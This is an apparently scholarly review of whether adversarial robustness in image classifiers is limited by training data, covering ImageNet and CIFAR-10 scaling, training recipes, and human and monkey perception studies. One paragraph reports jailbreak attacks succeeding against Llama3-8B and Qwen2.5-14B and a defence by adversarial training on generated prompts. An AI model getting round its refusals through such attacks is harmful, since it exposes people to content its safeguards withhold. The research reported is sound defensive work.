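The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, produced the 71.0% mentioned at the start. Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that ran the CIFAR-10 size experiments) wanted to know whether adversarial training benefits from scale as ordinary training does. The obstacle was the amount of computation required. They estimated that training at full resolution and full attack strength on 5.12 billion samples would take about 250 times as much computation as training the previous best ImageNet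 model.

The training has two stages. In the first, which is much longer, the images are shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels or less and the attack takes only one or two PGD steps. The second uses 224 × 224 pixels and three steps. On a ViT-B/16, the first stage alone gave 39.3% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and the second raised it to 52.5%. Training at full resolution throughout gave 54.5%, so the two-stage method saves computation but lowers robust accuracy by two points.

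Web images come with captions rather than class labels, so the researchers froze the text half of a pretrained CLIP-style model and trained the image half to match each attacked image to its caption. This lets the network learn from any captioned image, but it also brings in knowledge from the text half's training data. The size of the text half made no difference to the result.

Their best network, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters called ViT-g/14, trained on ImageNet-1K and on DataComp-1B, a set of 1.3 billion captioned images that its makers had filtered from a pool of 12.8 billion. The comparison with the previous record holder, a Swin-L trained on ImageNet-1K alone, looks like this:

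| | Swin-L | ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.28 million | about 1.3 billion |
| Parameters | 197 million | 1,013 million |
| Training computation (relative) | 1 | 12 |
| Clean accuracy | 78.9% | 83.9% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 59.6% | 71.0% |

Of the 11.4-point gain in accuracy under attack, 5.0 points come from higher clean accuracy and 6.4 from a smaller drop when the model is attacked. The gain closed 28% of the gap to 100% accuracy. If the thousandfold increase in images accounts for the whole gain, each tenfold increase added an average of 3.8 points.

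The same network was also much more robust to types of perturbation it had not trained on. It had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the largest change to any pixel. Compared with the previous best for networks trained this way, its robust accuracy was 14.2 points higher against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the total length of the change, and 12.9 points higher against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes. These gains suggest that the network had not merely adapted to its training attack.

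### Separating data from model size

The 11.4 points can't all be credited to data, because the record network was also five times as large and had far more training, including a last round at 336 × 336 pixels. Resolution could explain a point or two, since an earlier ImageNet model that Wang and colleagues list rose from 57.7% to 59.4% robust accuracy when tested at 320 pixels instead of 224.

Their smaller runs allow a partial separation. The table gives robust accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million images in 19,000 classes, and LAION-400M is a less carefully filtered web collection. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are the same design in increasing sizes. "Samples" counts the images processed in the first stage, including repeats.

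| Network | Training data | Samples | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | + ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | + ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | + ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
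| ViT-L | + LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | + DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Only one pair of rows differs only in the training data. The ViT-L gained 1.4 points when ImageNet-21K replaced ImageNet-1K with the same number of samples. This small gain is the cleanest estimate of the effect of a tenfold increase in images. It is probably too low, because 256 million samples are 200 passes through ImageNet-1K but only about 20 through the larger set. With three times as many samples, the gain was 3.6 points. Some of that extra gain comes from longer training, although training the ViT-L for longer on ImageNet-1K alone brought diminishing returns. A fair range for the ViT-L is therefore 1.4 to 3.6 points per tenfold increase in images.

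This increase can't come mainly from more examples of each tested class. ImageNet-21K contains all of ImageNet-1K, but most of the images it adds show things outside the 1,000 tested classes, and it has only about 680 images per class, roughly half as many as ImageNet-1K. Pictures of other objects seem to improve robustness on the tested classes too, so images per class is too narrow a measure of how much data a network has.

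#### Larger networks and larger datasets together

Moving from the ViT-L to the ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K but 2.2 on ImageNet-21K, a pattern that defenders of the data-scarcity explanation predict. The extra gain from enlarging the model and the dataset together was therefore 2.0 points, compared with only about 0.8 on CIFAR-10, though the ImageNet test is easier. The ImageNet comparison is also imperfect because the ViT-H trained on smaller images in the ImageNet-21K run than in the ImageNet-1K run.

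The largest step in the table, from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B, is the hardest to interpret. The ViT-H gained 7.7 points with 100 times as many images and 6.5 times as many training samples. From ImageNet-1K to DataComp-1B, it gained 13.3 points with a thousand times as many images, or 4.4 points per tenfold increase, and 20 times as much training. The researchers saw no sign of saturation. On CIFAR-10, however, a tenfold increase beyond a million generated images added less than one point to a network of fixed size. One plausible reason for the difference is that web photographs, unlike generated images, add new information. But the ViT-H is also a much larger network, and the two experiments differ in almost everything else.

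No small network such as the ViT-B was trained on a billion images, so it is unknown how much of the 13.3 points a small network could have gained. The ViT-g was not trained on ImageNet-1K alone either. The ViT-L gained 7.5 points from LAION-400M, or about 3.0 per tenfold increase in images, which is less than the ViT-H gained from DataComp-1B. The cause could be the ViT-L's smaller size, its shorter training or its less carefully filtered images.

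The choice of architecture gives a further hint that data was short. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, has more assumptions about images built into it than a vision transformer. On ImageNet-1K the ConvNeXt-B was ahead of the ViT-B by 1.7 points, but with LAION-400M added, the larger ViT-L was ahead of the ConvNeXt-L by 3.7. Built-in assumptions are worth most when examples are scarce, as Schmidt and colleagues' theorem would suggest. (Both networks were larger in the second comparison, so size may have contributed to the reversal.)

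Architecture and training recipe strongly affect robustness even when the training images stay the same. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with the same budget. Their AutoAttack accuracy ranges from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for a Swin-L. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that even minor changes to architecture and training have a significant effect. The 20-point spread among the four networks is larger than the whole gain from a billion web images, although much of it is the difference between old and new designs.

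A later result suggests that web photographs may not be essential. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% on ImageNet-1K under AutoAttack with generated images and larger models. They report that the training loss began to oscillate, causing overfitting that they had to suppress. Their lead of 0.54 points over the ViT-g is too small to mean much, because chance alone moves such a score by about 0.6 points if they used the customary 5,000 test images. Earlier attempts to add generated images on ImageNet, including those of Gowal and colleagues, gained less than a point, so much of the improvement since then probably comes from larger models and better training.

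The objection from scale is therefore much weaker against the claim about adversarial training. Networks trained on a billion attacked images are considerably more robust than their predecessors, and they were still improving when the researchers stopped. But the objection is right that these gains took far more resources. With a thousand times more images, five times as many parameters and twelve times the computation, the networks still misclassified 29% of test images under attack and 16% without an attack.

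### Language models

Language models are also vulnerable despite training on vast amounts of text, since people can still word requests to get answers that the models should refuse. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Without further defences, at least one attack succeeded for each of 100 harmful requests. The researchers then generated varied prompts for each kind of harmful behaviour and trained the models to refuse them, while also perturbing the models' internal representation of each prompt. As the number of distinct prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%, or about 27 points per tenfold increase. The quality of the prompts mattered as much as the number, since one effective prompt per behaviour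 gave better protection than sixteen ineffective ones. Training on generated prompts without the internal perturbations left 88% of the requests open to at least one attack, compared with 36% when training included both. The fall in attack success as prompts were added looks much like the steep early part of the CIFAR-10 curve, but this is only an analogy, because the attackers could rewrite a request freely instead of making only small changes. The strongest attack also used the same kind of generator as the training prompts, which may make the defence look more effective than it is.

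## Robustness gained with the training set held fixed

Between 2018 and 2021, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 16 percentage points among networks trained only on the dataset's 50,000 training images. The number of images a network needs therefore depends on the training method as well as the task. Defenders of the data-scarcity explanation can argue that better methods get more out of scarce data, while critics can argue that the methods removed some other obstacle. Tests of the same method with and without extra images provide the most useful evidence on this question.

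### CIFAR-10 with its own 50,000 images

The early and late figures come from different tests. The 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2018 was accuracy under PGD. A network of the same kind scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, which appeared two years later. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) traces the best AutoAttack results achieved without additional data, starting from that 44.04%. The 57.14% in the table comes from the copy of the leaderboard in Gowal and colleagues.

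| Year | Main change | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Early stopping | 53.42% |
| 2020 | Tuning and a larger network | 57.14% |
| 2021 | Augmentation with weight averaging | 60.07% |

The 60.07% is probably still the best result of adversarial training on these photographs alone. The leaderboard can't confirm this, because it lists networks trained on generated images as using no extra data.

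Early stopping explains most of the jump from 44% to 53%. When Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 without generated images, it scored 9.1 points higher at its best epoch than at its last. The 2019 TRADES network also benefited from early stopping.

The choice of loss function matters much less. In *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), TRADES beat plain adversarial training by 0.9 points on both a ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10. A newer loss in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) beat TRADES by at least 0.6 points under AutoAttack in every setting, without extra or generated images. The lead was again larger under the weaker test, 40-step PGD, at 1.36 points or more.

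Rice and colleagues gained 1.4 points against PGD by doubling a network's width. Smooth activation functions, which round off the sharp corner in the usual ReLU function, may add a little. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) lists two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks. The one with the smooth GELU function scored 35.60% and the one with ReLU scored 34.84%, but different groups trained them.

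Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged network for testing. In the comparisons in *Robust Alignment*, a PreActResNet-18 with weight averaging scored 49.89%, while a ResNet-18, a nearly identical design, scored 46.74% without it. The code also differed, so the gap of about three points is only a rough estimate of the gain from averaging.

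*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* explains why weight averaging helps. Snapshots from one training run can have similar robust accuracy but withstand attacks on different images, and averaging their weights combines their strengths, much like a vote among several networks. This works best if the snapshots are about equally robust, but robust overfitting makes the later ones less robust. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels, prevents this decline. Rice and colleagues had found that mixup and cutout were no better than early stopping, but they did not combine them with weight averaging. Combining CutMix with weight averaging raised the record robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07%.

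Architecture can help even without more parameters. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adversarially trained one large network that contained over a hundred million smaller ones, then sampled 1,000 of these and trained each for three more epochs. Networks with more connections between their layers were more robust, and a linear rule based on which connections were present separated the 300 most robust from the 300 least robust with 98.7% accuracy. The networks built from this finding gained about five points of robust accuracy over standard architectures while using fewer parameters. The main comparison used 100-step PGD, and a stronger attack such as AutoAttack could well shrink the gain.

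These gains don't add up, because early stopping, weight averaging and CutMix all counter the same robust overfitting.

#### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Progress since then has been slow. *Robust Alignment* tested weakening or omitting the training attack on images whose predicted label flips under an attack with only a tenth of the usual budget. This hardly changed the final robustness and could improve clean accuracy, whereas weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. The method therefore uses a weaker attack on the easily flipped images. It also makes two altered copies of each image and penalizes the network when its prediction for a blend of the attacked copies differs from a blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones.

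A WRN-28-10 trained with this method reached 52.10%, against 51.88% for TRADES. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs (0.31 points). A PreActResNet-18 trained with the method and weight averaging reached 51.65%. The best earlier method in that comparison, RPAT from 2025, scored 50.75%, only 0.03 points above a method from 2023.

Such comparisons often use weak baselines. The 52.10% reported in 2026 is below the 54.44% baseline that Gowal and colleagues obtained in 2021 with the same architecture and the same 50,000 images. A method that improves on a plain baseline may not improve the best recipe.

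Two other recent results are hard to compare with these. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that an add-on that changes the strength of internal signals improves a ResNet-18 by 4.99%, but this is measured in the paper's own "ensemble accuracy", not with AutoAttack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that its training method, BETA-AT, beats older methods at the last step of training. The older methods have usually overfitted by then, so stopping them early may remove part of that lead.

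### A fixed layer in place of training images

Schmidt and colleagues tested directly whether a change in the network can replace training images. Their theory of binary data had suggested that rounding each pixel to black or white would make robust learning as cheap as ordinary learning. They therefore replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, these compute

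$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If an attacker brightens a black pixel by up to ε, both filters still output zero, so the perturbation disappears before the rest of the network can react to it. Most of an MNIST image is black background.

When the researchers repeated their experiment with training subsets of different sizes, networks with the fixed layer needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, the layer gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness with no other change to the network or its training. The original network could have learned such filters, so fixing the layer only reduced what the network could represent, and extra capacity cannot explain the gain. The layer supplied knowledge about the images that the network would otherwise have had to learn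 from examples.

On CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are not close to binary, the same layer made no significant difference. The MNIST result fits the data-scarcity account well, but it also shows that how much data is enough for a task depends on the network.

### Training recipes for vision transformers

On ImageNet, changes to the training recipe have brought some of the largest gains, and they point to a different obstacle. Debenedetti and colleagues began with XCiT-S12, a vision transformer with 26 million parameters, and the recipe that works best for it in ordinary training, which heavily alters the images by blending them together, distorting them and erasing parts. With adversarial training, the model reached 28.70% robust accuracy, well below the 35.51% of a similarly sized ResNet-50.

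They changed the recipe in three steps, always with the same 1.28 million images:

- Raising the perturbation budget gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.66 points.
- Dropping the heavy augmentation and keeping only crops, flips and small colour changes added 9.42 points.
- Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tenfold added another 3.00 points.

The final score was 41.78%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. In ordinary training, the new recipe lowered the same architecture's clean accuracy from 80.53% to 78.96%, so it helped only in adversarial training. Gains varied by architecture, with 5.2 points for the transformer DeiT-S and only 0.6 for PoolFormer-M12. A ConvNeXt-T that had failed to train at all under the old recipe reached 44.44%.

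Heavy augmentation is a standard remedy for too little data, so removing it should have hurt these networks if a shortage of images had been their main constraint. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the attacks already make training so hard that the augmented images use up capacity without improving generalization. Larger versions of the network also did better, reaching 45.24% with 46 million parameters and 47.60% with 104 million. But the gain from weight decay suggests that a data shortage may have played a part, since weight decay usually helps by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy.

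Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, weakened the attacks used early in training by randomly blocking the gradient through some of the network's attention blocks and removing the perturbation from randomly chosen image patches. They phased out both changes over the first epochs. On ImageNet, this raised a ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.81% to 34.62% and its clean accuracy from 62.34% to 69.10%. The AutoAttack accuracy of Swin-B, another transformer, rose only from 37.91% to 38.61%. All these networks trained for ten epochs, so the method may mostly speed up learning, and longer training could shrink the difference.

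The same researchers found that a ViT-B with random starting weights reached only about 30% robust accuracy on its own CIFAR-10 training images, whereas the wide residual network of 2018 had fitted the same 50,000 images almost perfectly. Whether CIFAR-10 looks too small or too hard to fit therefore depends on the network. Pretraining on ordinary ImageNet classification improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and a small ImageNet subset by about 16 points on average. Pretraining adds data, so the dataset is no longer fixed, but the extra images seem to have helped mainly by making the training set easier to fit. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has more than ten times as many images as ImageNet-1K, was no better than pretraining on ImageNet-1K.

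### Better methods compared with more images

On CIFAR-10, better methods and larger networks raised robust accuracy by 16.0 points using only the original photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues' still larger network, trained on 300 million generated images, reaches 73.71%, a further gain of 13.6 points. Bunzel lists 75.28% for the same network with the MeanSparse add-on, but that lead disappears under an adapted attack. Early stopping accounts for most of the gain without generated images. Since the early-stopped network of 2020, other methods and larger networks have added 6.7 points, about half as much as the step to generated images.

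Better training methods can make up for a lack of extra images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues trained a network on 500,000 additional web photographs. It scores 59.53% under AutoAttack according to RobustBench, about three points less than under the PGD attack in their paper. In 2021, training with CutMix and weight averaging reached 60.07% without those photographs, though with a different network.

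On ImageNet, methods and model size have improved robustness more than additional data has. When Debenedetti and colleagues submitted their paper, the leaderboard's best network scored 38.14%. The plain Swin-L that led in mid-2024 scored 59.56% after adversarial training on the same 1.28 million images. That is a gain of 21.4 points with about three times as many parameters. Moving to more than a billion web images and a network five times larger added another 11.4 points.

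Later methods raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 60% with the same training images, so the dataset cannot have limited the earlier networks to 44%. A shortage of images can at most explain the error that remains under the best method.

### When the benefit of a method shrinks with more data

A method that makes better use of scarce images should help less as images become plentiful, while one that removes another obstacle, such as a network that is too small or hard to train, should help as much or more. The table compares four changes on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard scores in the second and third rows come from Gowal and colleagues, with the baselines given above.

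| Change | Gain with 50,000 photographs | Gain with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 9.1 points | About zero with 500,000 or more generated images |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 3.1 points | 0.5 points |
| WRN-70-16 instead of WRN-34-20 | 0.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Weight averaging | Positive, but smaller when the network overfits | Positive |

Early stopping is the clearest case of a method that compensates for too few images, since enough generated images make it unnecessary.

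Adversarial weight perturbation, which Dongxian Wu and co-authors introduced in 2020, attacks the network's weights as well as the images during training. Its benefit is only a sixth as large when training also uses web photographs. The smaller amount of remaining error can't explain this, because the method also removes a smaller share of that error, 1.3% compared with 6.6% without the photographs. The comparison is imperfect, since the two networks differ slightly in depth and the 1.3% figure depends on the assumption that Wu and co-authors built on the recipe of Carmon and colleagues.

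The larger network was hardly better than the smaller one with 50,000 photographs, but it was 3.1 points better with external data. Capacity became a constraint only once there was enough data, which supports the defenders' claim that data and model size have to grow together. Both networks come from the same group, but other training settings may have differed.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that weight averaging still raised robust accuracy with external data, even though ordinary training then showed no sign of overfitting. Weight averaging therefore does more than compensate for a small dataset.

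This comparison is mostly missing for the newest methods. Wang, Ye and colleagues explain that research on adversarial training conventionally excludes additional data to keep comparisons fair, and the loss in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* was also tested without any. The theoretical case for *Robust Alignment* does assume a shortage of images. Like the proof by Carmon and colleagues, it relies on about √d unlabelled examples in the two-cloud problem. In practice, however, methods of this type replace those examples with altered copies of the training images, which are not independent samples, so the proof does not cover them. Running *Robust Alignment* on a few million generated images would show whether its advantage of 0.9 points remains.

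## Comparisons with human vision

Critics of the data-scarcity explanation often point to people, who seem to learn what a frog looks like from a few frogs and still recognise one under a perturbation that fools a network. If both observations hold, robustness does not require an enormous training set and networks must lack something else. But researchers have found small perturbations that mislead people, and the number of images a person has seen depends heavily on how one counts.

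### Relabelling the images that defeat the best network

The human ceiling of 90.46% comes from a small experiment by Bartoldson and colleagues. Their record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process images, then tried to classify the attacked versions of those images. The three people worked through batches of 100 in a web application, in their own time over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also classified the unaltered versions, for a total of 5,258 images each.

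On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Every person did worse on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, by 25% on average, so the perturbations affected them. If that figure means percentage points, they also mislabelled about one in nine unaltered images, because the images are only 32 × 32 pixels and the ones the network got wrong include some of the hardest. Those errors would account for about three of the 9.5 points between the human ceiling and 100%.

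The researchers then had to separate images that no longer showed their original class from images that people had mislabelled. They called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers agreed on the same wrong class, as with a horse that the attack had made to look like a dog. The rest showed no clear object.

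| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images brings the network about six points closer to 100%, so they explain a good part of why 100% is out of reach. They explain none of the network's 17-point gap with the human estimate, because removing them does not narrow it.

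That estimate is an upper bound on human robustness. People saw only perturbations that AutoAttack had chosen to fool the network, and an attack aimed at the human visual system would presumably fool them more often. The calculation also counts people as correct on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, although they never saw those images. The network's 73.71% is its accuracy under an attack designed for it, so the 17-point gap overstates the human lead in robustness.

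As a ceiling for networks, 90.46% is uncertain in both directions. Three people are a tiny sample, and more careful observers might recognise more of the same images. Attacks on a less robust network would also disturb people less, so the ceiling depends on which network the attack targets. (Its closeness to the limit near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted for unlimited data may be partly luck.)

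Other work supports the finding that the usual CIFAR-10 budget can change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an audience that looked at two images attacked within 8/255 and consistently chose the model's wrong label from a short list of classes. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two images and an informal audience. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers judged whether an image had been altered. They were right more than half the time at budgets of 4/255 and above, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Noticing a perturbation is different from being fooled by it, but the standard budget is clearly not imperceptible.

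Attacks during training can also change an image so much that its label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like a dog, or a mixture of the two, after the ten-step PGD attack they used for training. The network was still trained to classify it as a horse. Some robust training error may therefore come from mislabeled images like this one, and a larger training set attacked in the same way would contain more of them.

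### When a person counts as fooled

If someone calls the attacked photograph of a horse a dog, we could say that the person made a mistake, or that the attack turned the photograph into a picture of a dog. Under the second description, nobody who looks carefully can be wrong, so people are perfectly robust by definition and comparing them with networks would be meaningless.

The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) favours one definition for people and networks. A convincing adversarial example for either would be a small perturbation that makes them choose any class other than the original. This treats the two consistently, but it counts the deceptive CIFAR-10 images as human errors, whereas the relabelling study attributes them to the attack.

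Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, kept the original label as the correct answer but used perturbations small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still give that label. This avoids the problem of invalid images, but the experiment can only show errors people make under a time limit. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledged that testing people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than human labels.

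### Attacks that carry over from networks to people

Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so researchers attack networks and then test whether the perturbations also work on people. Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer in front that blurs images roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. They allowed perturbations of up to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

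Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of noise patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. To check that the perturbation did not merely spoil the picture, the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation added upside down. Flipping the perturbation kept its size and texture but removed almost all of its effect on networks.

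Participants were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair of classes they worked on. In another test, neither of the available answers was right. For example, participants had to label an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. They chose the class that the attack aimed at more often than chance.

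Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the effect size for what is apparently the same experiment. The perturbation raised the error rate by roughly four to nine percentage points over the flipped control. In a repeat of the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. Extra time reduces the harm but may not remove it, although such a large perturbation may have hidden useful parts of the picture.

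Their other experiments used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and about 390 people took part in each. Participants looked at two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, the researchers perturbed one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat. Both copies showed the same omelette, so any consistent preference had to come from the perturbations.

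Even at 2/255, people slightly preferred the image that the networks preferred. In this last design, they agreed with the attack on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%, while a network that was not used to create the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. This comparison is fairer than most because the attack was designed for neither the people nor that network. When participants had to name the object in a single image, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget.

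Forced-choice tests can exaggerate the similarities between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could anticipate the labels networks would give to a wide range of fooling images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, traced much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With different answer options and images, agreement fell to near chance. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection because people gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on the question, but its two-point effect is small.

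### Robust networks as guides to human weaknesses

Perturbations made with ordinary networks may not fool people well, because many of the patterns these networks depend on mean nothing to a person. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with perturbations from adversarially trained versions of it. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine animal categories, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

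The study limited the ℓ2 length of perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The largest of its main limits was 30. Random noise of that length does not stop people from recognising an object, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

At a budget of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network barely changed people's answers. With perturbations from a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers picked a target category in advance, people chose it 60% of the time. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category, at the same budget, did not have this effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so these errors do not depend on a very brief glimpse.

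The result undermines the assumption that human vision is stable around every photograph, but it is weaker evidence about the smaller changes allowed in robustness benchmarks. The usual ImageNet budget allows a change of up to 4/255 to each of an image's 150,528 values, which gives a maximum ℓ2 length of 6.1. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes each value by about 20 brightness levels. Even with the most effective network, perturbations had to reach a length of about 9 before people chose the intended category more than 10% of the time. That is longer than the budget allows, so this method would probably steer few people within it.

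Large ℓ2 budgets also let an attacker change what people see in an image. Tramèr and co-authors showed in 2020 that a perturbation longer than about 20 is enough to do this by pasting in an object, without consulting any model. If 90% of viewers no longer recognise a picture as a dog, its correct label may have changed.

The study's most useful result for the data question is a comparison between people and a second network, which had the same design as the first but was trained from a different random start. Both faced perturbations computed for another system, and people needed about twice as much perturbation for the same rate of disruption. The gap is only about twofold even though the network has an old architecture and learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The networks that now lead the ImageNet leaderboard might trail people by less, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison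 with them.

The factor of two describes people's resistance to one family of attacks. Gaziv and colleagues regard their estimates of human sensitivity as lower bounds, since a closer model of the brain should find more effective perturbations. It is harder to argue that people are less sensitive than estimated, because the existing attacks would still work on them even if someone found better ones.

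*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision, then makes the narrower claim that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. The narrower claim is true of ordinary networks but only partly true of robust ones. The paper attributes the difference to the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set of natural images that people see as that class. An attacker can therefore change an image of a dog in an enormous number of directions that make the network classify it as a cat. Training photographs cover only a tiny part of that space, so a realistic number of ordinary photographs alone probably could not shrink the network's set to human size.

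### Attacks on neurons in a monkey's brain

Experimenters can record directly from a monkey's visual system and improve the attack from day to day. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons respond to complex features and objects. They fitted a robust network to the sites' responses, attacked this model, and showed the monkey the resulting images for 100 milliseconds each. They then refitted the model to the new responses. Over six days, the attacks grew considerably more effective.

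The researchers measured sensitivity as the largest change a perturbation could cause in the response of a neuron or network unit, divided by the response's normal variation across unaltered images. Units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The comparison favours the brain, because they used exact gradients to attack the networks but had only an imperfect model for attacking the neurons.

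Each site responds strongly to some kinds of object and weakly to others, but small perturbations could even reverse this preference. On average, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4, which is below the usual ImageNet budget, raised the response to a non-preferred image to the level of a preferred one. At a length of 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. Human volunteers could not reliably detect the shortest perturbations in the study, which had a length of 1. They were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

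If single neurons are no more robust than units in an adversarially trained network, it is puzzling that people and monkeys seem to behave so much more robustly than networks. Guo and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may be less robust than it looks, or that the brain corrects errors by combining many neurons. An attack on one site only has to change one response, whereas changing what the monkey sees may require many neurons to shift together. But changing a network's answer may also require many units to shift, and a small perturbation can do that. The experiment does not show whether the brain combines its neurons in a way that better resists attack.

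People are more robust than any network to the perturbations that researchers can currently compute. The margin is enormous over ordinary networks and moderate over adversarially trained ones. Zimmerli and colleagues tested six people with visible geometric masks instead of gradient attacks, and the participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. Nobody knows how people would do against an attack with full access to their visual system.

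### Counting what a child has seen

The other premise is that people need far fewer examples. A rough count of fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one point, suggests otherwise. Assume three fixations a second and 16 waking hours a day:

$$3 \times 3{,}600 \times 16 \times 365 \approx 63 \text{ million a year}$$

That gives about 315 million fixations by the age of five, close to the 300 million distinct generated images used for the 2024 CIFAR-10 record. By the age of 21 the total is about 1.3 billion, roughly the number of captioned web images that Wang and colleagues used for their largest ImageNet network. Young children sleep more than eight hours a day, and with 12 waking hours the five-year total falls to 237 million. Even so, if every fixation counts as an image, a five-year-old has seen about as many as the CIFAR-10 network trained on the most images.

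Most of those fixations are near-duplicates, however, since a child may look at the same kitchen for an hour. If the scene changes substantially only once a minute, each distinct scene accounts for 180 fixations. A child would then see about 1.75 million distinct scenes in five years, slightly more than the number of photographs in ImageNet. The one-minute figure is only an illustration, but it shows that two reasonable ways of counting can differ by a factor of nearly 200, enough to support either side of the argument.

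The network's image count is also inflated, because all 300 million images derive from the same 50,000 photographs, whereas the near-duplicates a child sees are at least new views of the real world.

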